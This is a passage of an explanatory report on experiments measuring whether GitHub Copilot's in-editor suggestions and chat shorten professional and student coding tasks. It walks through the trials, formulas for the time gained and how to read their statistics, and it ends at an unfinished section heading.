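# Does GitHub Copilot shorten coding tasks for professional developers? Suggestions, chat and both together

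## How Copilot is used and how time savings are measured

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant for writing software. GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, sells it by subscription, and developers use it mainly inside their code editor. They can have it suggest code at the cursor, ask it questions in a chat window, or do both during one task. In several experiments, developers finished sooner with suggestions alone or with chat alone. Whether using both saves more time than using one is much less certain, because researchers have rarely assigned developers at random to use both.

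### Suggestions, chat and agents

An in-editor suggestion is code that Copilot proposes while the developer types. It appears at the cursor as dimmed "ghost text", sometimes completing the line and sometimes adding a whole block. The developer can press Tab to accept it, press Escape to dismiss it, or keep typing. *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, part of Microsoft's manual for its Visual Studio Code editor, also describes a newer kind, the next edit suggestion. Copilot uses the developer's recent edits to propose another change, possibly elsewhere in the file. For example, if someone adds a parameter to a function, Copilot can offer to update the code that uses the function.

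Suggestions draw on little code and arrive quickly. According to the manual, Copilot looks at the current file and other open files. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2026), a study of 22 employees of the software company SAP, describes a narrower window of a few lines above and below the cursor. Next edit suggestions run many times a minute, so GitHub's engineers trimmed what they send to the model each time. In the talk *How GitHub Copilot Serves 400 Million Completion Requests a Day*, GitHub engineer Cheney gave an average response time of under 200 milliseconds. GitHub's October 2025 post *Copilot* put most responses under 400 milliseconds. At that speed, a suggestion takes up the developer's time mainly because it has to be read and judged, even when it turns out to be useless.

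Chat starts only when the developer writes a request. In the side window, the developer can ask what a piece of code does, or request a fix or a test, and then follow up on the answer. According to Visual Studio Code's *Understand context in AI agents*, the model receives the message along with the conversation so far, any files the developer names and, depending on the settings, the file or selection on the screen. Copilot can also search an index of the project for relevant passages, though it does not send the whole project with every request. The wait for a response depends on the model, the length of the answer and how much searching comes first, and the developer also spends time writing the request beforehand.

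In-line chat puts a small request box inside the code. The developer opens it with a keyboard shortcut and types an instruction, often after selecting the lines to change. Visual Studio Code's *Inline chat and Quick Chat* explains that the request covers the code in the active editor, though Copilot may use other files as background. Copilot replies with a diff, a display of proposed additions and deletions, which the developer keeps or undoes. The response time again depends on the model and the size of the edit. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues counted in-line chat as chat. In a file that belongs to an ongoing chat session, the same shortcut now opens the side window by default, so a researcher cannot tell from the keystroke alone which kind of chat a developer used.

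An agent takes a goal instead of a question. It searches the project, reads and edits files, and runs commands, and each result feeds into its next request to the model. When GitHub introduced agent mode in February 2025, it described a loop that continues until all the subtasks are complete, with the agent correcting its own errors. The response time is then the length of the whole job, and the developer may work on something else in the meantime. GitHub's current feature list classes chat and suggestions as "assistive", for use while a person works on a task, and agents as "agentic", able to work without direct supervision. Agents typically still need approval for sensitive actions such as running a command, but GitHub (2026) introduced a preview setting in the spring, Autopilot, that lets them approve their own actions.

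### What "Copilot" meant, year by year

The date of a Copilot trial largely determines whether it tested suggestions, chat or both. Copilot entered beta testing in June 2021. A year later, SiliconANGLE's *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022) described a tool that proposed the next line of code, or sometimes a complete method, as the programmer typed. GitHub opened it to all individual developers on June 21, 2022, still as a tool that "suggests code in your editor" (GitHub, 2022). A 2022 trial of Copilot therefore tested only suggestions.

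GitHub Copilot Chat entered a limited beta in July 2023 and opened to individual developers in September, according to Neowin's *GitHub Copilot Chat is now generally available for developers and organizations* (2023). GitHub (2023) announced general availability on December 29, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model, and included chat in every Copilot plan. From 2024 onward, "with Copilot" can mean suggestions, chat or any mix of the two, unless the researchers switched one off or recorded what each person used.

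Copilot gained agents during 2025. In *Copilot Next Edit Suggestions (preview)*, Murtaugh and Holland (2025) announced early versions of next edit suggestions and agent mode in February, and GitHub began rolling out agent mode to all Visual Studio Code users in April. At its Build conference, Microsoft (2025) presented a separate coding agent. The current version, called the cloud agent, makes its changes on a branch of the project and can open a pull request, a proposed set of changes for colleagues to review.

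In October 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* still called code completion the most widely used Copilot feature. But the focus of development has shifted. The release notes that GitHub (2026) published on November 16 give the most prominence to agent sessions and two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Time savings that researchers measured with models from 2022 or 2023 may not hold for these newer ones.

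### What a time experiment needs

Suppose a group of developers finish a task in 30 minutes on average with Copilot. To tell whether it saved them time, researchers need to measure how long comparable developers take on the same task without it. If developers choose whether to use Copilot, the more enthusiastic ones end up in the Copilot group, and they may also be faster. Random assignment avoids this problem because the developers in the two groups then differ only by chance.

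However, whatever is being tested has to be assigned at random. An experiment that randomly assigns access to Copilot measures the effect of access. If participants then choose between suggestions and chat themselves, the comparison between suggestion users and chat users is no longer randomized. For example, a developer may well open the chat window because the task is already going badly.

Some participants will not finish the task, so researchers need to decide how to count them before seeing the results. Dropping them makes the group that struggled more look faster than it was, because its slowest members are left out. If the clock stops when someone gives up, a developer who quits after four minutes looks faster than one who solves the problem in six. A time limit helps only if the analysis treats an unfinished task as one that would have taken longer than the limit. Whatever the rule,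 readers need to know how many people failed to finish under each condition.

The finished code also has to be correct. A developer can accept wrong code with one keystroke, but that saves no time if someone has to fix it later. The usual check is a set of automated tests that the code must pass.

Researchers can compare separate groups, one with Copilot and one without, or compare the same people working both ways. Developers differ in speed, so a comparison between separate groups needs many participants to detect an effect. Having each person work both with and without Copilot largely cancels out those differences, which is why small studies tend to use this design. However, nobody can solve the same task afresh twice, so the researcher needs several tasks of similar difficulty and has to vary which of them are done with Copilot. Practice and fatigue also affect whatever comes second,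 so the order has to vary too. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues combined the two designs. Half their participants worked first without Copilot and later with it, while the other half had it in both sessions.

### Reading the results

In this report, "time saving" means the percentage by which task duration falls. In the best-known trial, which Brandebusemeyer and colleagues cite, Peng and colleagues found that programmers finished a web-server task 55.8% faster with Copilot, meaning that they took 55.8% less time. A task that took 100 minutes without Copilot would take 44.2 minutes with it, so the programmers worked at about 2.3 times the speed. Misreading the figure as a 55.8% increase in speed would give a time saving of only 36%.

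Many studies analyse the logarithm of task duration instead of the minutes themselves. Task times are lopsided, with a few very long ones that can dominate an average, and taking logarithms tames them. It also turns ratios into differences, which suits an assistant that might cut a short task and a long one by a similar share. Call *b* the natural log of the time without the assistant minus the natural log of the time with it. Then

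time saving = 1 − exp(−*b*)

If *b* were 0.30, for example, the saving would be 26%, since exp(−0.30) is 0.74, and a typical 20-minute task would fall to a little under 15 minutes. When *b* is small, it nearly equals the saving (0.05 gives 4.9%), but the difference increases as *b* grows, and a *b* of 1 means a saving of 63%, not 100%. A negative *b* means that the assistant slowed people down. At −0.20, for instance, tasks took 22% more time. Some papers subtract in the other order, so the sign is worth checking.

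Any such estimate comes from a limited number of people and tasks, and another sample would have given a different number. A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. If *b* is 0.30 and its standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise, is 0.12, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with time savings of 6% to 41%. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

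A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the assistant actually made no difference. In the example it is about 0.01. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the assistant is useless, and it does not indicate whether the saving is large enough to matter.

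A high p-value does not prove that there is no effect. Suppose a second condition gives a *b* of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.15. The p-value is 0.18, so the result is not significant, but the confidence interval runs from 10% more time to 39% less, so the saving could still be large. The result also doesn't show that the second condition is worse than the first. The difference between them is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.19 if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. To claim that one way of using Copilot beats another, a researcher has to test that comparison directly.

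Each extra comparison also raises the risk of a false positive, a difference that appears only by chance. Four conditions (no assistant, suggestions, chat, both) make six pairs, and six independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. Careful researchers adjust their p-values upward to allow for this.

### Time, output and felt productivity

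Researchers use "productivity" to mean more than task duration. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different markers, their term for any measure of productivity or something close to it. The typical paper used about five.

Some of these markers count output, such as lines of code or pull requests, but a developer can produce more of either without finishing anything sooner. The share of suggestions that developers accept is no better a measure of time saved. GitHub's engineers stopped tuning their model mainly for acceptance because this risked favouring many short, simple suggestions.

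Other markers record how productive people feel. Time was the most common category in the review, but as many time markers relied on participants' impressions as on objective measurement. "Task completion time" could be a direct measurement in one paper and a rating on an agreement scale in another. On some scales, a slowdown cannot be distinguished from no change, because a developer in either situation could disagree with the statement that the tool improved their productivity.

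Results based on developers' perceptions were positive more often than objective results. Wittig and colleagues classed 71% of the 90 perception-based results as positive and 7% as negative. Of the 77 objective results, 55% were positive and 14% negative, and most of the rest showed no effect. This contrast is only suggestive, and it does not show that the same developers overrated their own speed. Several results often came from one paper, so the reviewers treat their statistical test as exploratory. The two sets also cover different outcomes, with bug counts and repository activity among the objective ones.

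Of the 27 papers that studied productivity explicitly, only 15 discussed circumstances that might have affected their results. They named 44 such factors, 21 of which appeared in only one paper. Junior developers tended to gain more than senior ones, for whom the findings conflict, and gains tended to shrink as tasks became more complex. Because the measures and settings differed so much, the reviewers judged it infeasible to pool the studies into one average effect. They compared only the direction of the results, so an estimate of the minutes saved has to come from individual trials.

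## In-editor suggestions on their own

In 2022, when Copilot offered only suggestions, two research teams timed programmers with and without it. In one trial, the Copilot group finished in less than half the time. In the other, Copilot users were about a minute faster on ten-minute tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either outcome is possible because programmers have to spend time evaluating a suggestion before it can save them any.

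### What one suggestion costs and saves

A suggestion appears when the developer pauses. The developer may wait a moment for it, then reads it and either accepts it or keeps typing. After accepting it, the developer still has to check the code, perhaps by running it or looking up an unfamiliar function, and may have to edit it. Accepting a suggestion saves typing, and sometimes saves the developer from having to remember or search for the right code.

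Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, turned these steps into a formula. If rejecting a suggestion leaves the developer with the same code to write as before, it simplifies to

time gained = *p* × (*W* − *E*) − *R* − *L*

On average, a suggestion saves time only if *p* is greater than (*R* + *L*) / (*W* − *E*), where *p* is the probability that the developer accepts it. *R* is the time spent reading the suggestion, and *L* is the time spent waiting for it (zero if the developer keeps typing). *W* is the time it takes to write the code unaided, including any thinking and searching, and *E* is the time spent checking and repairing the suggestion after accepting it. The developer spends time reading and waiting for every suggestion but can save time only on those accepted.

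Suppose a piece of code takes 30 seconds to write, while a suggestion for it appears instantly, takes 4 seconds to read and, if accepted, takes 6 seconds to check and repair. Such suggestions save time if the developer accepts more than one in six. At an acceptance rate of one in three, the average gain is 4 seconds per suggestion, including rejected ones. One accepted bug that takes ten minutes to find would cancel the gains from 150 suggestions. If checking and repair take 20 seconds instead of 6, the developer loses a little time on average at the same acceptance rate.

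A realistic acceptance rate for suggestions is about one in three. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues at the toolmaker JetBrains reported that users of its code editors accepted 31% of the suggestions they saw. They compared this with 27.5% for Copilot in 2022. The comparison is rough because the products differ, but developers evidently still turn down most of the suggestions they see. A developer loses almost nothing by typing straight past a suggestion, but loses time by stopping to read several lines and then rejecting them.

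Measuring the whole sum is hard. When Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict reading time from the code and the suggestion, their best model explained only 13% of the variation, so they estimated the probability of acceptance instead, which is easier. Using records of 168,000 suggestions to 535 programmers, they calculated that a filter could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions shown, and that programmers would have rejected 95% of those anyway. The same suggestion can help someone who is stuck and interrupt someone who is halfway through a line. When they also knew what the programmer was doing at that moment, their accuracy in predicting acceptance rose from 62% to 84% in a smaller data set.

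JetBrains tested a filter of this kind on real users. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from suggestions seemed to fall by 10% to 14%, but those declines were not statistically significant. A higher acceptance rate may therefore just mean that the tool shows fewer suggestions.

### The web-server trial

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues ran the experiment behind the 55.8% figure in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They hired 95 professional programmers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 without it. Most were aged 25 to 34 and lived in India or Pakistan, and they averaged six years of coding experience. The Copilot group watched a one-minute introductory video. Both groups could search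 the web and use the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

Participants all had to write the same simple HTTP server, the kind of program that answers a browser's request for a web page, in JavaScript. The server only had to take the text of a request and return the right text in response, either the contents of a file or one of several error codes. It did not have to handle a network connection. Participants could see twelve automated tests but could not change them. The clock started when a participant received a copy of the project and stopped when a submitted version first passed all twelve tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

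Participants who finished the task took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it (p = 0.0017). The 95% confidence interval for the time saving ran from 21% to 89%, which would reduce a 161-minute task to somewhere between about 127 and 18 minutes. The trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but much weaker evidence of how much it helped. Four people took more than 300 minutes, all of them without Copilot, and Peng and colleagues found that the result held without those four.

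The averages cover only those who finished. GitHub's *Research*, the company's own account of the experiment, gives completion rates of 78% with Copilot (35 of 45 people) and 70% without (35 of 50). If those who didn't finish were mostly slow, the true saving may be larger than 55.8%, because the group without Copilot lost more of them. But some may have quit for other reasons. The job advertisement mentioned Copilot, and programmers who then had to work without it may have been less motivated. Comparing medians would have avoided much of the problem, because more than half of each group finished and the researchers could have counted everyone else as slower than the median. The difference in completion rates was well within chance, with a confidence interval from 11 percentage points lower with Copilot to 25 points higher.

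Peng and colleagues also found signs that programmers with less experience, those who coded for more hours a day and those aged 25 to 44 benefited more than others. This evidence is weak because the researchers tested eight characteristics at once on a small sample, and the p-value for experience was 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for daily hours and age were 0.017 and 0.030, but neither would stay below the threshold after a standard correction for eight tests.

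At the end, both groups estimated how much Copilot had helped or would have helped them. The average answer was a 35% gain in productivity, which Peng and colleagues describe as an underestimate. Taken literally, a 35% gain in productivity is a time saving of only 26%, so the estimate fell further below the measured saving than it appears. However, the programmers without Copilot gave the same average after watching a one-minute demonstration, so those who had used it may have been reporting a general impression instead of what they had noticed while working.

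Microsoft and GitHub had a commercial interest in the outcome. Of the four authors, Peng worked at Microsoft Research, two worked at GitHub, and one was at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Random assignment and automatic timing left the researchers little room to influence the result once the trial began, but they had more room beforehand, when they chose the task.

A toy web server probably suits Copilot well. It is a familiar exercise, and OpenAI had trained Codex, the model behind Copilot at the time, on public code from 54 million repositories. The task came with an exact description and ready-made tests, and there was no existing code to understand. Much professional work has none of these advantages. The confidence interval does not account for how the result would vary across tasks, because the study tested only one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may differ by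 task and language, and that they did not examine code quality beyond the tests.

### A smaller trial with no clear saving

*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) used three short Python tasks: deleting two columns from a data file (easy), collecting all the links on a web page (medium), and drawing a chart to a detailed specification (hard). The 24 participants were 23 university students and one software engineer. Each did one task with Copilot and a different one with IntelliSense, the editor's ordinary autocomplete, which suggests one word or symbol at a time. The researchers varied the order of tasks and tools, allowed web searches, and limited each task to 20 minutes.

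The average time was 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense (p = 0.53). Five participants failed to finish with Copilot and two with IntelliSense, a difference that could also be due to chance. The individual times show that the Copilot average leaves out the five failures. Counting every failure as 20 minutes would put both averages between 11 and 12 minutes, leaving almost no difference.

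In three of the five failures with Copilot, the participant accepted wrong code and then could not fix it. One participant accepted a regular expression, a compact pattern for searching text, to pull the links out of the web page. Regular expressions are hard to get right for this job, and Python has libraries that read the page's structure directly. The participant recognised that the code was wrong but kept trying to repair it until time ran out. The suggestion was quick to read, but *E* in the formula took up the rest of the session. Half the participants said Copilot's code was hard to understand or change. Even so, 19 of the 24 preferred Copilot, often because it gave them somewhere to start.

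The two trials' headline results differ but do not necessarily contradict each other. Working back from the p-value, Vaithilingam and colleagues' result has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 44% less time with Copilot to 23% more. That overlaps with Peng and colleagues' interval, a saving of 21% to 44%. The SAP study's estimate for suggestions alone, a saving of about 37%, also falls within the overlap, although developers in that study chose how to use Copilot. A moderate saving would therefore be compatible with all three studies, and the smaller trial mostly shows that 24 people working on ten-minute tasks are too few to detect it.

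The trials also differed in ways that could have changed Copilot's effect. Peng and colleagues studied paid professionals on a task that took hours and rewarded them for speed. Vaithilingam and colleagues studied mostly students on tasks that took minutes, for a fixed $20 gift card. One bad suggestion can take up all the available time on a short task, while a longer task gives the developer more time to recover and more chances to benefit.

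### Where the minutes go

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined how programmers using Copilot divide their time between activities such as writing, reading and repairing code, which total task time doesn't show. Each of the 21 participants spent up to 20 minutes on a coding task with Copilot, then immediately watched a recording of the session and assigned each stretch to one of twelve activities. The participants included engineers, researchers and graduate interns from the authors' own organisation. Eleven had never used Copilot before.

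The programmers accepted 34% of the suggestions. Checking suggestions took the most time, 22.4% of the session on average, while writing new code took about 14% and waiting for a suggestion 4.2%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. Including waiting for suggestions and wording requests, Copilot-related activities took 51.5%. Before chat, programmers made such requests by writing a comment in the code, such as "split the data into train and test sets", and pausing for Copilot's suggestion.

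Some of the checking and editing replaced time that the programmers would otherwise have spent writing the same code or searching for it, so the 51.5% is not all overhead. Seventeen of the 21 said they finished faster with Copilot, but the study had no condition without it and so cannot show whether they did. The shares of time may also depend on experience with Copilot, since new users may need longer to judge its suggestions.

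The recordings also show that programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it properly, perhaps because code is easier to read once it is in the file with normal colouring, or because they wanted to see what Copilot would propose next. On average, programmers accepted these suggestions about 3 seconds after seeing them, but the total was 15 seconds including the checking that followed. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. A usage log that stops at acceptance would make these suggestions look quick and successful because it would leave out the later checking and editing.

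*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 55 students in an introductory programming course. They used a purpose-built assistant that suggested one line at a time using Google's Gemini 3 model. On average, each student accepted 17.1 suggestions with the Tab key and left them unchanged, and accepted another 17.7 but modified them immediately. Students therefore edited about half of the lines they accepted, even though the lines were short and came from a far newer model than the one in the 2022 studies. A few heavy users raised both averages, so the figures do not describe a typical student.

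Hutchison and colleagues also included deliberately wrong suggestions, such as a line that counted down where the program needed to count up. Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a strong correlation of 0.73. This is partly because a student who accepts everything will accept the wrong lines too. The result still shows that accepting suggestions quickly can save reading time but let errors through. It is unclear how far this applies to professionals, because they have more experience spotting wrong code.

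### Acceleration and exploration

Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, offer a possible explanation for why suggestions help only in some situations. They watched 20 programmers, fifteen from universities and five from industry, use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes each while talking through their work. From the recordings they identified two ways of working. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write next and uses Copilot to write it faster. In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to find an approach, a function or a piece of syntax.

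During acceleration, programmers mostly typed and accepted short suggestions that matched what they had in mind. They checked suggestions by looking for an expected function name or the familiar shape of a loop, which took very little time. Long suggestions distracted them because they felt they had to read them. Three participants had switched Copilot off before the study, citing this kind of distraction.

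Exploration was slower. More than half of the requests during exploration were comments written for Copilot, compared with 13% during acceleration. Programmers opened a pane with up to ten alternative suggestions, compared them, read code line by line and consulted documentation. They were also more willing to accept a large block and rework it. In total, participants spent 249 minutes interacting with Copilot in exploration and 105 in acceleration. Participants who used the programming language professionally spent more time in acceleration, while tasks with unfamiliar libraries led to more exploration.

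Peng's programmers may have been accelerating and Vaithilingam's exploring. The description of Vaithilingam's programmers is plausible because collecting links and drawing charts required libraries that some of the students did not know, and this unfamiliarity contributed to several failures. Barke and colleagues saw similar trouble. One of their participants accepted code that opened a file for reading only, could not work out why the program failed to write to it, and never finished.

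The first half is harder to believe. Peng's trial advertised the task as taking about an hour, but programmers without Copilot took an average of 161 minutes. Someone who already knew each step would not need that long to write a toy web server. The programmers probably spent much of the time working out how HTTP requests and responses are structured, and Copilot could supply many of those details. Less experienced programmers also seemed to gain more, and in Barke and colleagues' study such programmers spent less of their time accelerating. Exploration may therefore explain much of the saving in Peng's trial as well as the lack of one in Vaithilingam's.

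The formula shows why that is possible. Exploration raises the potential gain, because *W* now includes the searching and puzzling that a good suggestion makes unnecessary. But a programmer who does not know the answer also needs longer to read a suggestion and check whether it is right. Which effect is larger depends on how good the suggestion is and how quickly the programmer can find its errors. Peng's participants had twelve tests that could expose a mistake at once, while Vaithilingam's had a short written description of each task and, it seems, mostly had to judge the results for themselves. In acceleration, the possible gain and loss are both usually smaller.

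This remains a hypothesis. Neither trial recorded when participants were accelerating or exploring, and Barke and colleagues did not time anyone without Copilot. One of their tasks would be a good starting point for a direct test. It asked four participants to write a program that generates Fibonacci numbers, which they all knew how to do, and then to plot the results with a library they did not know well. Researchers could give developers both parts, choose at random which ones each developer does with Copilot, and measure the time saving separately for familiar and unfamiliar work.

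## Chat, and experiments that compare it with suggestions

A programmer who is stuck can describe the problem in the chat window instead of waiting for a suggestion. This takes more effort than pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, so the reply has to save more time to be worth it. In two experiments published in 2024, researchers assigned participants to either chat or suggestions, and neither experiment found a clear difference in speed. Both tested old models, mostly on students, and were too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either.

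### What one exchange costs and saves

In a chat exchange, the developer writes a request, adds whatever context the assistant lacks, waits, reads the reply, moves any code into the file and checks it. If the answer is wrong or incomplete, the developer asks again. The formula for suggestions extends to chat with two additions, a cost for writing each request and a count of the requests:

time gained = *p* × (*W* − *E*) − *n* × (*Q* + *L* + *R*)

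*Q* is the time spent writing one request and supplying its context, and *n* is the number of requests. As before, *L* is the wait, *R* is the reading time and *W* is the time the work would take unaided. *p* is now the probability that the exchange ends in an answer the developer uses, and *E* now includes the time spent moving that answer into the code as well as checking and repairing it.

Suppose a request takes 40 seconds to write, 10 seconds to answer and 30 seconds to read, and a usable answer takes another 40 seconds to move and check. Even if the first reply is always right, chat saves time only on problems that would take more than two minutes unaided. Code that takes 30 seconds to type would take two minutes with chat. On a ten-minute problem, one successful request saves eight minutes. If the developer needs three requests and has a 70% chance of getting a usable answer, the average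 saving falls to about two and a half minutes, and a failed exchange wastes four minutes.

*Q* and *R* can be large in practice. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) reports times for the separate steps for programmers who use software that reads the screen aloud. On average, they sent 8.4 requests during their tasks, spending 7.5 minutes preparing and writing them (about 54 seconds each) and 11.7 minutes reviewing the replies (about 84 seconds each). Sighted programmers can probably open a chat panel and skim a reply faster, so *Q* and *R* should be lower for them.

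Developers can reduce *Q* by writing less, but a vague request may need a follow-up. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) analyses a month of logs from a tool at Google that works much like Copilot's in-line chat. Most instructions were no longer than about 15 words. When an edit was unsatisfactory, the instruction had often left out specific details, how or where to make the change, its purpose or the relevant surrounding code. For example, one developer asked the tool to simplify some code, and the model shortened it but also changed what it did.

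In the logs, after rejecting an edit, developers most often started typing the code themselves (33.5% of cases), but in 24.3% they sent another request. About 7% of some 100,000 requests repeated the previous one word for word. After accepting an edit, developers most often deleted something in the same part of the code (32.9%) or, slightly less often, typed there (28.7%). Some of this was probably new work, but much of it looks like repair, which is part of *E*.

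Developers often send more than one message in a chat session. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,579 sessions from Copilot and Cursor, a rival code editor with a built-in assistant. Developers had stored these sessions in public GitHub repositories, mostly for personal or early-stage projects. The median session contained three messages from the developer, and the longest contained 156. Developers asked for something new in only 5.9% of all messages. They asked for changes to existing or unfinished code in 24.8%, reported a failure in 24%, and supplied context or set rules for the assistant in 14%. The data don't include time saved.

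Moving the code also takes time. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), students extended existing programs with and without Copilot. With it, they spent 21.3% of their coding time pasting from its replies and 6.6% accepting suggestions. They also spent more time writing requests and reading replies, and less time writing code, than they did without Copilot. But one student no longer had to switch between the code and Google. For a student like that, *W* includes web searches that chat can replace.

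A suggestion has almost none of this fixed overhead, since the developer writes no request and the code appears where it belongs. But chat lets the developer choose when to ask, so a reply doesn't interrupt a train of thought the way an unwanted suggestion can. Chat can also draw on more of the project and explain why something fails, which helps when most of *W* is spent finding the cause rather than typing the fix. Developers' preferences fit this account. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), the extended paper on the SAP study, participants favoured suggestions for simple changes and chat for debugging and for tasks that needed broader context or explanations.

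### Eleven minutes of writing requests

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial that shows how far these drawbacks can cancel the gains. Shen did the work as a fellow at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Tamkin works there. They recruited 52 programmers through a crowdwork platform and randomly assigned half to use a chat assistant. All had used Python for more than a year and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years.

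Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and retrieving records while handling missing ones. Everyone received instructions with examples and could search the web. The chat assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had access to the participant's code and could produce a complete, correct solution on request. Shen and Tamkin asked everyone to work as fast as possible, but also told them that a quiz on the library would follow. Each participant received a flat $150.

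According to Anthropic, the average time was about 23 minutes with chat and 25 without, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.391). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly a quarter less time with chat to a tenth more. Everyone with chat finished the second task, but four people without it did not finish within the 35-minute limit. The averages therefore probably understate the saving, since those four would have needed longer. The difference in how many people finished could still be due to chance.

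Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to time each request from when the participant began typing until the answer appeared, so the figure includes time spent thinking about the wording and waiting. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes on requests in total, nearly a third of the time allowed, and up to six minutes on a single request. Some sent as many as 15 requests. These are the extremes, but Shen and Tamkin attribute the lack of a significant time saving largely to participants who spent more than six minutes in total on requests.

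Speed also seemed to depend on how participants transferred the assistant's code into their own. The nine who pasted it finished fastest. Another nine retyped it by hand and four did some of each, and these thirteen were about as slow as the group without chat. Someone who retypes a solution spends time requesting and reading it, and still has to type it. Another four participants wrote most of their own code, asked only for clarification and were relatively fast.

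Participants differed just as much in what they asked chat to do. Four who had it write everything averaged 19.5 minutes, seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 22, and four who repeatedly asked it to debug or check their code averaged 31. These groups are tiny, and participants whose code kept failing had more reason to ask for debugging help, so the comparison does not show that asking for such help slows people down.

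Of the 25 participants with usable recordings, only 16 asked the chat for any code, which was the fastest route, and requests for explanations outnumbered requests for code by 79 to 51. Participants may have been preparing for the quiz, but the chat group averaged 50% on it, compared with 67% for the other group (p = 0.01). A developer on a deadline who expected no quiz might save more time by asking for the whole solution, but would probably learn less about the library.

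In an earlier pilot with 20 people on the same two tasks, by contrast, the chat group was significantly faster (p = 0.03), and 90% of its members finished in time, compared with 60% of those without chat. Recordings showed that participants without chat struggled with ordinary Python syntax, such as string formatting. Shen and Tamkin wanted to study the new library, so they added syntax hints to the instructions for the main trial. The hints may have removed some of the problems that chat had helped solve in the pilot. The pilot was very small, so chance could also explain much of the difference between its result and the main trial's, but it makes sense that chat saves less time when people already have good instructions.

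### GitHub's own study of chat

When Copilot Chat was new, GitHub tested it on 36 developers with five to ten years of experience who had used Copilot but not its chat. Each wrote parts of a web service that creates, reads and deletes objects, both with and without chat. They then reviewed another participant's code, again with and without chat, and looked at the comments on their own code.

The only result about time in GitHub's study is that code reviews were 15% faster with chat. GitHub published no average review times, confidence interval or p-value, and no times for writing the code. The other headline figures are based on ratings. For example, 85% of participants felt more confident in the quality of their code. GitHub credits some results to Copilot Chat and others to Copilot and Copilot Chat together, so it is unclear whether the developers also had suggestions switched on. Because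 GitHub sells the product, the 15% is best read as a vendor's claim about reviewing, and it is not evidence of how much time chat saves in writing code.

### One group of programmers, three tools

Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, compared chat and suggestions directly. Their 24 participants were 27 years old on average, and nine worked in software development. Each participant did three Python tasks, one with Copilot's suggestions, one with a chat panel running OpenAI's GPT-3, and one with neither. They could use a web browser for all three.

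The tasks were to analyse the words on a web page, transform a table of car production figures, and fill in a PDF template. The researchers divided each task into small requirements that participants had to meet in order. They systematically varied the order of the tools and the pairing of tasks with tools. The assignment was not quite random, but participants did not choose their tool, which is the most important advantage of random assignment here.

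Suggestions and chat each changed task duration compared with the browser (p = 0.028 and p = 0.025, respectively, after correction for multiple comparisons). Weber and colleagues plotted the times but did not state the averages. Duration is a poor measure in this study because each task had a nominal limit of 15 minutes, and most participants used about that much or slightly more. A slow programmer could reach the limit with much of the task undone.

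The number of requirements completed is more informative. Weber and colleagues found that participants implemented about 65% more requirements per minute with either assistant, so each requirement would take about 39% less time. The paper gives no confidence interval for the 65% figure, and with AI a few participants worked up to three times as fast as their peers, which would raise the average. The code was about equally good in all conditions, and met all the testing criteria for 14 participants with the browser, 12 with suggestions and 13 with chat.

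Chat and suggestions did not differ significantly in task duration or in requirements per minute, but participants used them very differently. They accepted an average of 12.6 pieces of code from suggestions, each about 43 characters long, and 5 from chat, averaging 205 characters. This is to be expected, because writing a chat request takes some effort regardless of how much code it asks for, so it makes sense to ask for a larger piece.

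The complaints also match the drawbacks in the formula. Six participants disliked switching between the editor and the chat panel, and three said the replies contained too much information. When using suggestions, five had trouble understanding the code quickly, and five said the lines were not what they expected.

Two features of the study probably made chat look better than it would at work. Participants could copy their written instructions straight into the chat panel, which reduced *Q* to a few seconds. One participant remarked that real tasks rarely come laid out like that. The programs were also short and self-contained, so participants had little context to supply. But this meant the study couldn't test whether chat can save time by searching a large project.

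### RealHumanEval

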